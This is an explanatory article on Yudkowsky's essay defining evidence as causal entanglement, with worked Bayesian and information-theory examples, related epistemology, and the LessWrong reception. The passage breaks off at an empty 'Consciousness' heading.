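# "What Is Evidence?": Yudkowsky's definition of evidence as causal entanglement

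## The essay and the Bayesian ideas behind it

*What Is Evidence?* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 22 September 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. He defines evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to what one wants to know about. He then draws conclusions from this definition about blind faith and about which beliefs should spread from one person to another.

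Yudkowsky is an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred blog posts on how to think, and in 2009 he started the community site LessWrong, which now hosts them. Readers call the collection the Sequences, and in 2015 his institute published an edited version as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. LessWrong's 2011 rerun of the essay has the September date. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography mistakenly has 22 July 2007.

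### The argument

Yudkowsky starts with the example of someone whose shoelace comes undone while walking along the street, and who soon believes that it is undone. Sunlight bounces off the lace, and some of the photons enter the eye and strike the retina. Their energy triggers nerve impulses, which the visual areas of the brain use to build a three-dimensional model of an untied lace. Each step is an ordinary physical event that causes the next, and the result is a state of mind that matches the state of the shoe.

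Yudkowsky defines evidence as any event "entangled, by links of cause and effect," with the target of inquiry, the thing whose state one wants to know. Two things are entangled when causal links between them cause their states to be correlated. He warns readers not to confuse this with quantum entanglement. In his shoelace example, the lace is the target and the light is the evidence.

Some causal links provide no evidence, though. If a machine beeps for both winning and losing lottery numbers, the beep doesn't help identify the winning ones, although entering the numbers caused it. Light from the shoe would be equally useless if the photons ended up in the same state whether the lace was tied or not. The event therefore has to differ for different states of the target. Yudkowsky adds in parentheses that, technically, there must be Shannon mutual information between the event and the target,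 relative to the inquirer's current uncertainty about both. The summary in the LessWrong rerun also splits the definition into a causal chain and an event that is more likely if reality is one way than if it is another.

Entanglement can pass from one thing to the next. In Yudkowsky's example, photons that bounce off a shoelace and hit a rock barely change the rock, so nobody could tell from it afterwards whether the lace was tied. Photons that hit photographic film change it in a pattern that depends on the lace, so the photograph can also serve as evidence. A working eye and brain also respond in a way that depends on the lace, and the result is a belief.

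If a person's retina ended up in the same state whatever light fell on it, that person would be blind. Yudkowsky applies this to belief systems that prize unconditional belief, held no matter what one sees or thinks. A brain that believed this way would end up in the same state whatever the facts were, so he takes the phrase "blind faith" almost literally. For the same reason, he argues that a belief is only worth having if one could in principle be talked out of it, though he admits this sounds paradoxical.

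A belief formed by working eyes and a working brain is also a physical state that differs depending on whether the lace is tied, so by Yudkowsky's definition the belief is itself evidence. If the walker truthfully tells a friend over the phone that the lace is undone, the words depend on the belief, which depends on the lace, so they are evidence too. Speaking and hearing are also causal processes. Yudkowsky concludes that "rational beliefs are contagious, among honest folk who believe each other to be honest."

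That condition requires the speaker to be honest and the listener to believe that the speaker is honest. Two sentences later, Yudkowsky repeats the claim with only the first requirement, this time saying what *should* happen. His claim should be judged by the longer wording.

He then reverses the argument. He is suspicious of people who say they believe something for private reasons that they cannot pass on. If a person's own picture of the world implies that their conclusions should not persuade anyone else, it also implies that those conclusions are not evidence, so they are not entangled with reality and therefore not accurate. Such a person should "apply a reflective correction, and stop believing." He thinks that anyone who really absorbs the point will stop automatically. The essay opens with the logician Alfred Tarski's remark that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if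 snow is white. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that nobody can coherently stop believing that the sentence is true and still believe that snow is white. He ends by challenging readers to explain why thought processes like theirs should systematically produce beliefs that mirror reality.

In the book edition he also narrows the subject to beliefs of fact, leaving emotions and morality aside.

### The definition in numbers

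The essay's only mathematics is a bracketed remark about mutual information, which Yudkowsky does not work through. His shoelace example can illustrate it.

Suppose that the lace is tied or untied with equal probability, and that an eye reports its state correctly 90% of the time, whichever state it is in. Before anyone looks, the probability of "untied" is 50%. This is the prior. Now the eye reports "untied". The chance of that report is 0.9 if the lace is untied and 0.1 if it is tied, so the report is nine times more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. That 9 is the likelihood ratio, the measure of how strongly the report favours one side. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, combines the two:

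posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 : 1) × 9 = 9 : 1

Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%, and this is the posterior.

This probability equals the eye's accuracy only because the prior odds were even. If the lace came undone one time in a hundred, the prior odds would be 1 to 99, and the same report would raise them to 9 to 99, or about 8%. Yudkowsky had made this point four years earlier in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003), an online introduction built around breast cancer screening. In his example, 1% of the women screened have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most doctors given the problem answer 70 to 80% because they leave out the prior.

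Mutual information answers a different question: how much will a look at the lace help on average, before one knows what the eye will report? Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, of probability p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 50%, the uncertainty about the lace is 1 bit. After either report from the eye, one answer has a probability of 90%, and the uncertainty falls to H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the report and the lace. A formula in Yudkowsky's later essay *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008) gives the same figure. It states that the uncertainty about a pair of things equals the sum of their separate uncertainties minus their mutual information. The lace and the report have 1 bit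 each and the pair has 1.47, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits.

If a machine always beeps, the beep has probability 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior equals the prior, and the mutual information is 0 bits. The 2003 introduction gives a similar medical example. If a scan is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 80% of women without it, a positive result leaves a 1% prior at 1%. Checking that two plus two equals four would also leave the prior at 1%, even though that test is positive for every cancer patient.

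Yudkowsky also uses "bit" to mean a doubling of the odds, so a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit. On that scale the eye's report is 3.2 bits. This measures how much one report shifts the odds, whereas the earlier figure of 0.53 bits is an average reduction in uncertainty that allows for the eye sometimes being wrong. Likelihood ratios multiply across independent tests, so two independent eyes that both report "untied" give a ratio of 81 to 1. A more obvious measure, the posterior divided by the prior, does not multiply in this way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Information Theory and the Symmetry of Updating* showed this with the same figures. Each test scores 9/5 alone, but the two together score 81/41 instead of 81/25.

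Because of the clause about current uncertainty, the same photons may be very informative to one inquirer and uninformative to another. For the lace that comes undone one time in a hundred, the same eye yields only about 0.025 bits on average, because there was so little doubt to remove. It yields nothing to someone already certain about the lace.

### Documented influences

In the standard Bayesian account, an event is evidence for a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, P(H|E) > P(H), and evidence against it when it lowers that probability. In the comments on the essay, one reader asked why Yudkowsky had not simply written that. Another replied that the probability definition covers what evidence is, while Yudkowsky's also explains how a camera or a person comes to have any. That reply seems about right, since Yudkowsky adds a causal account to the standard Bayesian arithmetic.

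He had told that story in 2003 as well. Near the end of the introduction, he explains that Bayes' theorem takes as its inputs the chance of a positive scan given cancer and the chance given no cancer because these numbers often describe causal relations directly. The machine detects 80% of cancers because of how it physically works, so it should still do so if doctors screen a higher-risk group in which 10% of the women are ill. The chance of cancer given a positive scan will change because it depends on the mix of patients. The theorem therefore has inference on one side and physical causation on the other, and he writes that it "binds reasoning into the physical universe." The 2007 definition is close to that line. The introduction also contains an earlier version of the passage on blind faith, arguing that nobody can raise a theory's probability without exposing it to tests that could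 have lowered it.

Yudkowsky's writing of those years also refers repeatedly to E. T. Jaynes and Judea Pearl. Jaynes was a physicist who treated probability theory as an extension of logic. Yudkowsky put him on the 2003 reading list, drew on him repeatedly in the sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), and quoted him on knowledge as power in the essay on thermodynamics. Pearl, a computer scientist, appears in *Fake Causality*, which Yudkowsky posted a month before *What Is Evidence?*. That essay explains Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and cites Pearl's 1988 book for the exact algorithm. In its example, rain makes the pavement wet, and the wet makes it slippery. A slippery pavement is evidence of rain, but someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about rain from slipping on it. The chain from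 lace to retina to belief is a diagram of the same kind. These references show that Yudkowsky was reading both men, but he mentions neither in *What Is Evidence?* and may not have taken the definition from either.

### Resemblances in the theory of knowledge

The three philosophers discussed below developed similar ideas about knowledge decades earlier. Yudkowsky doesn't name them in the essay, where the only thinkers he quotes are Tarski and Aristotle, both on truth. The three philosophers' ideas resemble his, but no borrowing is documented.

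Alvin Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) responds to a puzzle from Edmund Gettier. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, since the car he is driving is rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and justified, yet it isn't knowledge. Goldman argues that this is because Brown's being in Barcelona had nothing to do with why Smith held the belief. Goldman therefore adds the requirement that a person knows an empirical fact only if their belief is causally connected with that fact.

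Goldman's treatment of testimony closely matches Yudkowsky's phone call example. A fact causes a speaker to believe it, the belief causes an assertion, and the listener infers first the belief and then the fact. Goldman also includes background beliefs about the speaker's sincerity, which play the same role as Yudkowsky's honest people who believe each other to be honest. But Goldman requires more than a causal chain for knowledge. In one of his cases, a misprint makes a newspaper story deny what the reporter saw, and a reader who overlooks the word "not" ends up with the true belief. The chain from fact to belief is unbroken, but Goldman denies that the reader has knowledge, because the reader is mistaken about how the chain ran. Evidence in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't require a correct idea of the chain. It comes in degrees and can mislead, as the eye does one time in ten.

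In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), Goldman dropped his requirement that a belief be causally connected to the fact and required instead that a reliable process produce the belief. Yudkowsky's closing challenge, to explain why one's ways of thinking systematically produce true beliefs, is closer to this later view than to Goldman's earlier one.

Fred Dretske's account of information comes closest to the essay's technical remark. His book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from Shannon's theory. According to his précis of the book (1983), a signal carries the information that a thing has some property when the probability that it has the property is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. Jaeger (2004) describes Dretske's core idea as the claim that knowledge is belief caused or sustained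 by such information. Dretske and Yudkowsky both start from Shannon and allow for what the receiver already knows.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Dretske requires a probability of 1, so on his definition the 90% eye never carries the information that the lace is untied. One of his reasons is that if a message carries the information that a second event happened, and that event carries information about a third, the message should carry information about the third as well. Any threshold below 1 breaks this rule. Suppose the walker's friend on the phone mishears one report in ten. Two links that are each 90% reliable make a chain that is 82% reliable (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct steps, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two errors that cancel), so with a threshold of 90% both links would pass and the chain would fail. Yudkowsky's definition has no threshold, so the friend just has weaker evidence than the walker, 0.32 bits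 of mutual information against 0.53. Patrick Suppes also thought the demand for a probability of 1 was mistaken, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book.

Dretske's complaint about Shannon's measures is relevant to Yudkowsky's bracketed gloss. The measures are averages over all the signals a channel might carry, so they don't specify the content of any one signal. Mutual information can show that the eye is worth consulting, but one needs the likelihood ratio to determine which hypothesis a particular report favors, and how strongly.

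Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations*, also from 1981, gives the account of knowledge that most resembles the essay's retina example. For Nozick, a true belief is knowledge when it tracks the fact, meaning that the person would not believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. A blind retina and blind faith both fail the first condition. Yudkowsky's demand that minds come to believe "snow is white" if and only if snow is white is nearly equivalent to the two conditions together. However, Nozick requires only that belief and fact would vary together, while Yudkowsky's definition also requires a causal chain between them.

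## How Yudkowsky extended the definition and how it has been taught

Yudkowsky's definition covers what makes an event evidence but not how much evidence a belief needs, which he addressed in a follow-up post. In other essays he tried to derive the need for evidence from physics and used the definition to distinguish honest inquiry from advocacy. These essays make the best case for the definition because they apply it.

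### How much evidence a belief needs

*How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007) uses the example of a lottery that draws six balls from seventy, with one winner among 131,115,985 possible combinations. Yudkowsky imagines a black box that always beeps when someone enters the winning combination, and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio of a beep is therefore 4 to 1, or 2 bits. A player who entered every combination would hear a beep for the winner and for about 32.8 million losing combinations. With a second, independent box, about 8.2 million losing combinations would make both boxes beep.

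One might guess that evidence of 131 million to 1 would be enough to find the winner, but it gives only an even chance. A filter that strong lets through an average of one losing ticket out of 131 million. It also lets through the winner, so the player ends up with two tickets and no way to choose between them. Every further box multiplies the odds by four:

| Boxes that beep | Bits | Losing tickets that pass, on average | Odds that a passing ticket wins |
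|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 131,115,984 | 1 to 131,115,984 |
| 2 | 4 | 8,194,749 | 1 to 8,194,749 |
| 10 | 20 | 125 | 1 to 125 |
| 14 | 28 | 0.49 | 2 to 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.12 | 8 to 1 |
| 17 | 34 | 0.008 | 131 to 1 |

Yudkowsky requires a strong belief to have less than a 1% chance of being wrong, and he concludes that 34 bits of evidence are enough. It takes 27 bits to raise the odds from 1 in 131 million to even and another 6.6 to raise them to 99 to 1, so the exact requirement is 33.6 bits.

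The row for ten boxes contains his main warning. A player who stops at the first combination that sets off all ten has less than a 1% chance of having found the winner. A losing ticket would set off all ten only once in a million tries, but there are so many losing tickets that about 125 of them will pass for every winner. (Yudkowsky gives 131 because he rounds the ratio, 1,048,576, down to a million.) The player makes the same mistake that the doctors made with the breast cancer problem, on a larger scale. Yudkowsky compares someone who ignores the rule to a driver who dislikes the idea that cars need fuel. The driver can pretend that the car is moving, but it won't move without fuel.

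Commenters on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky uses "bits" in this essay for two different things. He first uses the unit to measure how improbable an outcome is. Someone who learns that an event with a probability of 1/8 has happened receives three bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. Soon afterwards, he uses 28 bits to mean a likelihood ratio of 268,435,456 to 1. The difference matters when the evidence is strong. Learning the winning combination from a perfectly reliable source provides just under 27 bits on the improbability scale and makes the player certain. On the likelihood scale, 27 bits gives the player a 51% chance of having the right combination, and no finite number of bits gives certainty.

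This difference doesn't show in the box example because the boxes never miss the winner. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by the chance of a false beep, and a beep is worth 2 bits on either scale. If a box missed the winner one time in ten, the ratio would be 3.6 to 1, or 1.85 bits. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by reading the 1/8 example as a general introduction to bits, but agreed that he could have written it more clearly. The complaint seems fair, but it doesn't affect the lottery results, because Yudkowsky calculates them all from likelihood ratios.

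### The argument from thermodynamics

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, Yudkowsky argues that a mind would have to break the laws of physics to form accurate beliefs without evidence. He starts from phase space, the set of all states a physical system could be in. Liouville's theorem, a result in classical mechanics, implies that a region of phase space keeps its volume as the system changes over time. In a toy world with a countable number of states, this means that four possible starting states must lead to four different end states.

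A refrigerator obeys this rule by moving uncertainty from one place to another. In Yudkowsky's example, system Y could be in any of four states and system X is in one known state. After they interact, Y is certain to be in its first state, but X could be in any of four. Y's entropy, here meaning uncertainty about its state, has fallen by 2 bits, and X's has risen by 2.

He then turns to a famous thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Maxwell imagined a being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that opens a gate for fast molecules in one direction and slow ones in the other. One side of a container would grow hot and the other cold, apparently for free. Yudkowsky's demon, M, and the water it acts on, Y, have four states each. The demon already knows which state the water is in, so M1 occurs only with Y1, M2 only with Y2, and so on. It uses this knowledge to put the water into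 its first state:

M1Y1 → M1Y1  
M2Y2 → M2Y1  
M3Y3 → M3Y1  
M4Y4 → M4Y1

Four states lead to four different states, as Liouville's theorem requires. The entropies also add up. Before the demon acts, the joint entropy is

H(M,Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − I(M;Y) = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits

where I is the mutual information between the two. Afterwards it is 2 + 0 − 0, which is again 2 bits. The water has gone from 2 bits of entropy to none, and the demon has used up its 2 bits of mutual information to get it there. In this sense, Yudkowsky writes, water whose molecules one knows completely really is cold, since one could extract electricity from it and leave an ice cube.

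Suppose the demon has blind faith and is in state M1 whatever the water is doing. To cool the water, it would have to turn M1Y1, M1Y2, M1Y3 and M1Y4 all into M1Y1, which Liouville's theorem rules out. Yudkowsky argues that if blind faith worked, one could build a demon that used it to turn warm water into electricity and ice. He concludes that a system can't gain mutual information about another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work, so anyone who wants accurate beliefs about something has to observe it.

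The physics supports the need for interaction better than the need for work. If two systems don't interact, even through something like light, nothing that happens inside either one can make them more correlated. This follows from probability theory alone, without any thermodynamics.

The claim about work is harder to defend for a single observation. Suppose the demon starts with a blank memory, M0, and records the water's state, so that M0Y1 becomes M1Y1, M0Y2 becomes M2Y2, and so on. Four states again lead to four states. The joint entropy is 2 bits before and after, yet the demon has gained 2 bits of mutual information. On the standard view in the physics of computation, the demon has to do the work later, when it wipes its memory to make room for the next observation. Wiping turns four states of the memory into one, so the entropy has to go somewhere else. The physicist Rolf Landauer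 proposed in 1961 that erasing a bit always creates entropy of at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that means about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

Yudkowsky mentions this view in parentheses and calls the distinction "just a matter of words and perspective." This is reasonable over a full cycle, because a blank memory is an orderly state that the demon uses up and must restore. But an observer with spare blank memory could in principle form an accurate belief without doing the work at that moment, so Yudkowsky's claim is safer as a rule about minds that keep observing than about each observation.

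Landauer's principle is disputed. In the standard derivation, which John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, sets out in *A Hot Mess*, erasing an n-bit memory reduces its possible states from 2ⁿ to one. Its entropy falls by nk ln 2, so the second law requires at least as much new entropy elsewhere. In *Waiting for Landauer*, Norton (2011) denies that erasure has to compress a memory's phase space and that uncertainty about random data is a source of thermodynamic entropy. The second objection also threatens Yudkowsky's argument, which treats an observer's uncertainty and thermodynamic entropy as the same thing. Norton adds that the processes physicists allow in this field can be combined into devices that erase data without the required increase in entropy and break the second law, so he thinks the theory is inconsistent.

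Jordan and Manikandan (2019) reply that Landauer's principle follows from basic thermodynamics and statistical physics and agrees with experiments. They also argue that if information could be erased without increasing entropy elsewhere, a Szilard engine, which turns knowledge of a molecule's position into work, could break the second law. Yudkowsky reasons in the same way, since both arguments assume the second law and infer the entropy increase that must accompany knowledge for the law to hold. This reasoning will not persuade someone who, like Norton, doubts that the accepted processes are consistent with the law. The dispute does not affect the need for interaction.

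Yudkowsky also leaves logical truths, and so belief in arithmetic, out of his argument. A reversible computer can work out logical truths while producing arbitrarily little entropy, so knowing them doesn't count as negative entropy, though he was still thinking through the formalism when he wrote. He says that his results hold for a reasoner who already knows every logical truth, and that one who doesn't will be less efficient.

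### Using the definition to test a conclusion

To judge whether a particular belief about a diagnosis or a used car is entangled with the facts, one has to look at how the belief came about, because thermodynamics can't settle the question. Yudkowsky gives an example in another essay from 2007. Two sealed boxes are for sale, and one contains a diamond. Various signs give imperfect clues. A blue stamp, for instance, is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favors B.

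A second person, who is simply curious, lists all the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. The two conclusions look similar on paper but have different causes. If the signs had been different, the curious person would have written a different number, but the arguer would have written the same sentence, so the arguer's conclusion is evidence of very little besides who paid more.

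In numbers, suppose that the diamond is equally likely to be in either box and that the bidding has nothing to do with the contents. The arguer's conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worth 0 bits. If the curious person's 85% estimates come true 85% of the time, this one is worth 85 to 15, or 2.5 bits. Yudkowsky allows that the arguer's conclusion could carry some information, since owners with a good case might be more willing to hire help, or owners with a bad case might bid higher. But whatever that correlation is, the arguer fixes it by writing the last line first, and no argument added above can improve it. (A listener may still learn something from the signs themselves, after allowing for how the arguer chose them.)

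Yudkowsky means this mainly as a check on one's own thinking. A driver who looks for reasons not to repair squealing brakes is really following the rule "never repair anything expensive." How well the driver fares depends on that rule, however good the reasons sound. He warns readers not to use the idea to dismiss opponents, because someone determined to keep their opinions can call anybody a clever arguer. An advocate who points out that the sun is shining has still given a good reason to think it is daytime. In 2011 he picked the difference between these two ways of reaching a conclusion as the single most important concept to convey about rationality.

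The test works well because one only has to ask what would have changed the conclusion. It is harder to apply to oneself than to the arguer, whose motive is clear from the auction, because people often don't know which of their own reasons came first.

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Yudkowsky applies the same idea to deception. Each fact is entangled with so many others that a lie about one may require lies about the rest. A man who invents a business trip has to invent a client, and then an excuse for why nobody can call his boss. A geologist might see at a glance that a pebble didn't come from the beach where someone claims to have found it. Yudkowsky admits that many lies succeed and that most entanglements are too weak to use. A penny's gravity pulls very slightly on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell by observing the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails.

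### How learners meet the idea

In the book edition, *What Is Evidence?* is the second of ten essays in *Noticing Confusion*, a sequence on how rational belief works, and the lottery essay, *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, is the fourth. Most organized teaching of the definition has consisted of reading and discussing the essays. In 2011 LessWrong members were going through Yudkowsky's old posts in order. The rerun post for the lottery essay listed ways to take part: rereading and discussing the day's post, putting up the next one, or writing summaries for the site's wiki.

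Those summaries became a common introduction to the idea. The one for *What Is Evidence?* ends by warning that a belief not formed through such a causal chain "cannot be trusted", and the organizers of a 2015 *Rationality Reading Group* reused it word for word. The wiki also had a short entry on why beliefs require observations, which gave the thermodynamic argument in one sentence: knowledge is a correlation between belief and reality, which is mutual information, which is a form of negative entropy. The summary in the rerun of the thermodynamics essay likewise says that a rational mind does thermodynamic work. Both omit Yudkowsky's caveats about erasure and logical truths.

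The essay's meaning changed when it was condensed further. LessWrong's team later chose about fifty posts as *Highlights from the Sequences*, and in 2022 a reader named Akash published notes on each, describing them as personal takeaways. According to the note on *What Is Evidence?*, evidence should not be able to happen in all possible worlds or to explain both a claim and its opposite. This leaves out cause and effect and is too strict. The 90% eye can report "untied" whether or not the lace is tied, yet its report is good evidence. Akash's note on the lottery essay defines bits only by improbability, the confusion the commenters had complained about. The note on *The Bottom Line*, the essay with the two boxes, keeps the practical advice but drops the language of entanglement.

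The *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, which the site's lead administrator posted in May 2023, is on the list of pages that link to the essay. It uses the standard Bayesian definition of evidence and doesn't include the word "entangled". It also explains that moderators review every newcomer's first post and comment, and are more likely to approve one that shows an understanding of the site's ideas about reasoning, including probabilistic reasoning and curiosity about where one might be wrong.

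The essay has spread through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. The movement's online forum hosts a copy and a Japanese translation. The translation uses *motsure* for entanglement in physics and *karamiai* for Yudkowsky's sense, which makes the two easier to distinguish than in English. It also loses a pun. Yudkowsky writes that photographic film will "contract" entanglement from light, as one contracts a disease, but in the Japanese sentence the film makes the shoelace's tangle shrink. The essay was the first reading for a *Rationality Book Club* session advertised on the forum in January 2024.

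A weekly group reads the Sequences over pizza at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. The pages for two of its sessions, on 12 November 2024 and 3 February 2026, link to "What Is Evidence?". In *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #68*, Garrett (2026) asks people to do the reading beforehand and to look for each essay's most important point, its weakest point or error, and a way to apply it in their own lives.

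However, a reader can understand an idea without knowing how to use it. A participant in the 2015 reading group said he thought he understood another essay in the same sequence, on why nobody can expect evidence to favor their theory on average, but he didn't know what to use it for or how to notice when he was failing to use it.

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, tried to teach such habits through a game. In his first design, from 2013, players investigate rumors by asking each character where they heard them, and the game draws a network showing where every piece of evidence came from. If many characters report the same thing but all got it from one television documentary, their reports count for much less. This is close to tracing the path from the shoelace to the belief. *Bayes Academy: Development report 1* describes an early prototype of the resulting game, which was meant to teach Bayesian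 networks and probabilistic reasoning. *Bayes Academy* (Sotala, 2015), his master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, covers the game's development. By then he had cut much of the story and turned it into a simpler puzzle game. In *Help me test out my Bayes Academy game*, he asked players to fill in questionnaires before and after playing. Such questionnaires can measure whether players learn the game's concepts, but finding out whether they go on to check where their own beliefs came from would take a longer study.

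## Whether evidence needs a causal link, and whether a link is enough

In the first comment under *What is Evidence?*, a reader proposed a definition under which e is evidence about X whenever P(X|e) differs from P(X), however the two came to be related. The reply treats this definition and Yudkowsky's as complementary, but Yudkowsky's requires a causal link. Anything that changes a probability without a causal link is therefore evidence under the reader's definition but not under Yudkowsky's.

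### Changed probabilities and causal links

Another commenter on *What is Evidence?* describes someone who is about to go for a drive, sees a black cat cross their path, and goes back indoors. The cat might not have appeared, and the person's culture treats it as an omen, so seeing it raises the person's probability of misfortune. The cat is therefore evidence of misfortune if P(X) stands for the person's own probabilities, but not on Yudkowsky's definition, because cats have no causal link to accidents.

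A LessWrong member once gave a case that can't be dismissed by saying the person's probabilities are bad. Someone who believes that Alice is their birth mother gets an anonymous email from a woman who says she is their birth mother and has cancer, so they infer that Alice has cancer. In fact another woman gave birth to them and sent the email, but Alice happens to have cancer too. The recipient reasoned well and reached a true conclusion, yet Alice's illness had no part in causing the email.

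In the same discussion, another member proposed calling the email internal evidence but not external evidence. Internal evidence makes it rational for someone to change their mind, given what they already believe. External evidence depends on the fact itself, so it would have turned up less often, or not at all, if the hypothesis had been false.

Yudkowsky's definition partly fits both sides. The causal links it requires call for external evidence, but his bracketed gloss measures mutual information relative to the inquirer's current uncertainty, and by that measure the email does carry information about Alice. Internal evidence is enough to explain why somebody changed their mind. But Yudkowsky wants to explain why minds end up with true beliefs, and internal evidence with no causal link behind it leads to true beliefs only by luck, which is a good reason to keep the causal clause.

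Evidence can share a cause with its target instead of being caused by it. A drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a coming storm, so the barometer is evidence of the storm even though neither causes the other. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this because he asks for correlated states that result from "links of cause and effect between them" and doesn't specify a direction.

Someone who knows the causal route can also recognize when to stop trusting a correlation. Suppose a storm follows on 20% of days, and the barometer falls before 80% of storms and on 10% of other days. A fall then has a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 and raises the probability of a storm from 20% to 67%. But if a child has turned the needle by hand, its position doesn't depend on the weather, and the ratio drops to 1. Someone who uses the probability rule can account for the child, but they first have to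 realize that the child matters, and they can't learn that from past frequencies of storms and barometer readings.

The comments on *What is Evidence?* also contain the opposite case, a causal link that changes no probability. Two cards from a shuffled deck lie face down. Omega, a being with superhuman powers who appears in many LessWrong thought experiments, has promised to put a monument on the Moon if and only if the cards are the same color. Omega looks at both cards. Whatever the right card is, 25 of the other 51 cards match its color, so the probability of a monument is 25/51. Someone then turns over the right card, and it is red. Of the 51 cards that could be on the left, 25 are red, so the probability is still 25/51. Yet the right card helped cause Omega's decision, because if it had been black, with the same card on the left, Omega would have done the opposite.

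The commenter took this to show that something can be evidence even when P(X|e) = P(X). Seeing the red card does change some conditional beliefs, since a monument is now certain if the left card also turns out to be red. Another commenter replied that the red card is evidence for a different hypothesis, the joint one that either there is a monument and the left card is red, or there is no monument and the left card is black. This hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 before anyone turns over a card, and the red card makes it certain.

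The reply is right, and it agrees with Yudkowsky's gloss, because the color of the right card has no mutual information with the monument. The card affects the outcome, but the direction of the effect depends on the left card, which the observer hasn't seen. The lack of mutual information also depends on the deck having equal numbers of red and black cards. In a deck with 30 red cards and 22 black ones, a red card on the right would raise the probability of a monument from 50% to 57%.

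### Arithmetic

Cihan Baran, a reader whose comment Yudkowsky later answered, objected that some evidence isn't an event. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is conclusive evidence that no formal system can prove every truth of mathematics, but a theorem doesn't happen at a particular time or cause anything. Baran also couldn't conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, and suggested that blind faith in it might be justified.

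Yudkowsky responded to the second point in *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*. He can't conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false either, but he argues that his belief in it is conditional even if the fact is unconditional, because he can easily imagine a situation that would change his mind. In it, he gets up one morning, puts two earplugs down next to two others, and sees three, though none has disappeared. When he pictures the sum in his head, he also gets three, and getting four seems to require an extra one from nowhere. His pocket calculator and Google also give three. He would conclude that his memory of 2 + 2 = 4 was wrong, perhaps because of a neurological fault or because someone had hypnotized him, and he would be very confused. He would be convinced by the same combination of physical observation, mental visualization and other people's agreement that convinces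 him now that the answer is four.

Some LessWrong readers objected that the behavior of physical objects would prove nothing about arithmetic. One argued that if two pebbles and two pebbles made three, we should conclude that arithmetic doesn't apply to pebbles, since its theorems follow from axioms and not from counting things. The objection is fair when applied to the earplugs in Yudkowsky's story, but the story also includes the check he does in his head. Someone who made the same mistake every time they checked a proof would come to believe a false theorem, so even a belief about what follows from axioms depends on the experience of checking.

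In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky extends the causal account to pure thought. When you work out that 1 + 1 = 2 without looking at anything, you are "in effect, observing your own brain as evidence." With good enough equipment, you could learn the same thing by watching that neural activity in another person's brain. He also asks why eyes evolved if brains can produce accurate beliefs without looking, and why a thirsty hunter-gatherer can't find water that way.

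Another reader replied that a calculation differs from an observation. If two people repeat an experiment and get different results, both results may be sound, because their equipment may differ in some way that matters, but if they do the same sum and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake. The calculation is the same whether it is done by a brain, with pen and paper or on Babbage's Analytical Engine. It depends on the world only for reliable ink or gears, and their reliability doesn't depend on what the right answer is. The reader concluded that computation removes ignorance without any new information from the world, but accepted that mistakes rule out unconditional knowledge, which is most of what Yudkowsky was defending.

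A longer multiplication shows what remains in dispute. Hardly anyone knows 384,384 × 20,201 offhand, so when a calculator displays 7,764,941,184, most people would call the display evidence of the product. But the product has only one possible value, so in Shannon's theory its uncertainty is zero, and so is its mutual information with the display. To get a positive figure, one has to give some probability to mathematically impossible answers, as people who haven't done the calculation in effect do. Yudkowsky's phrase "relative to your current state of uncertainty" can perhaps be read to allow this.

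The causal clause is harder to extend to arithmetic. A calculator's circuits cause its display, but the product of two numbers doesn't act on the circuits. Yudkowsky can explain causally why a calculator or a brain follows the rules of multiplication, but that doesn't establish a causal link between the belief and the arithmetical fact. Goldman limited his causal requirement to empirical facts, and Yudkowsky could have done the same with little loss to his account.

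### Consciousness

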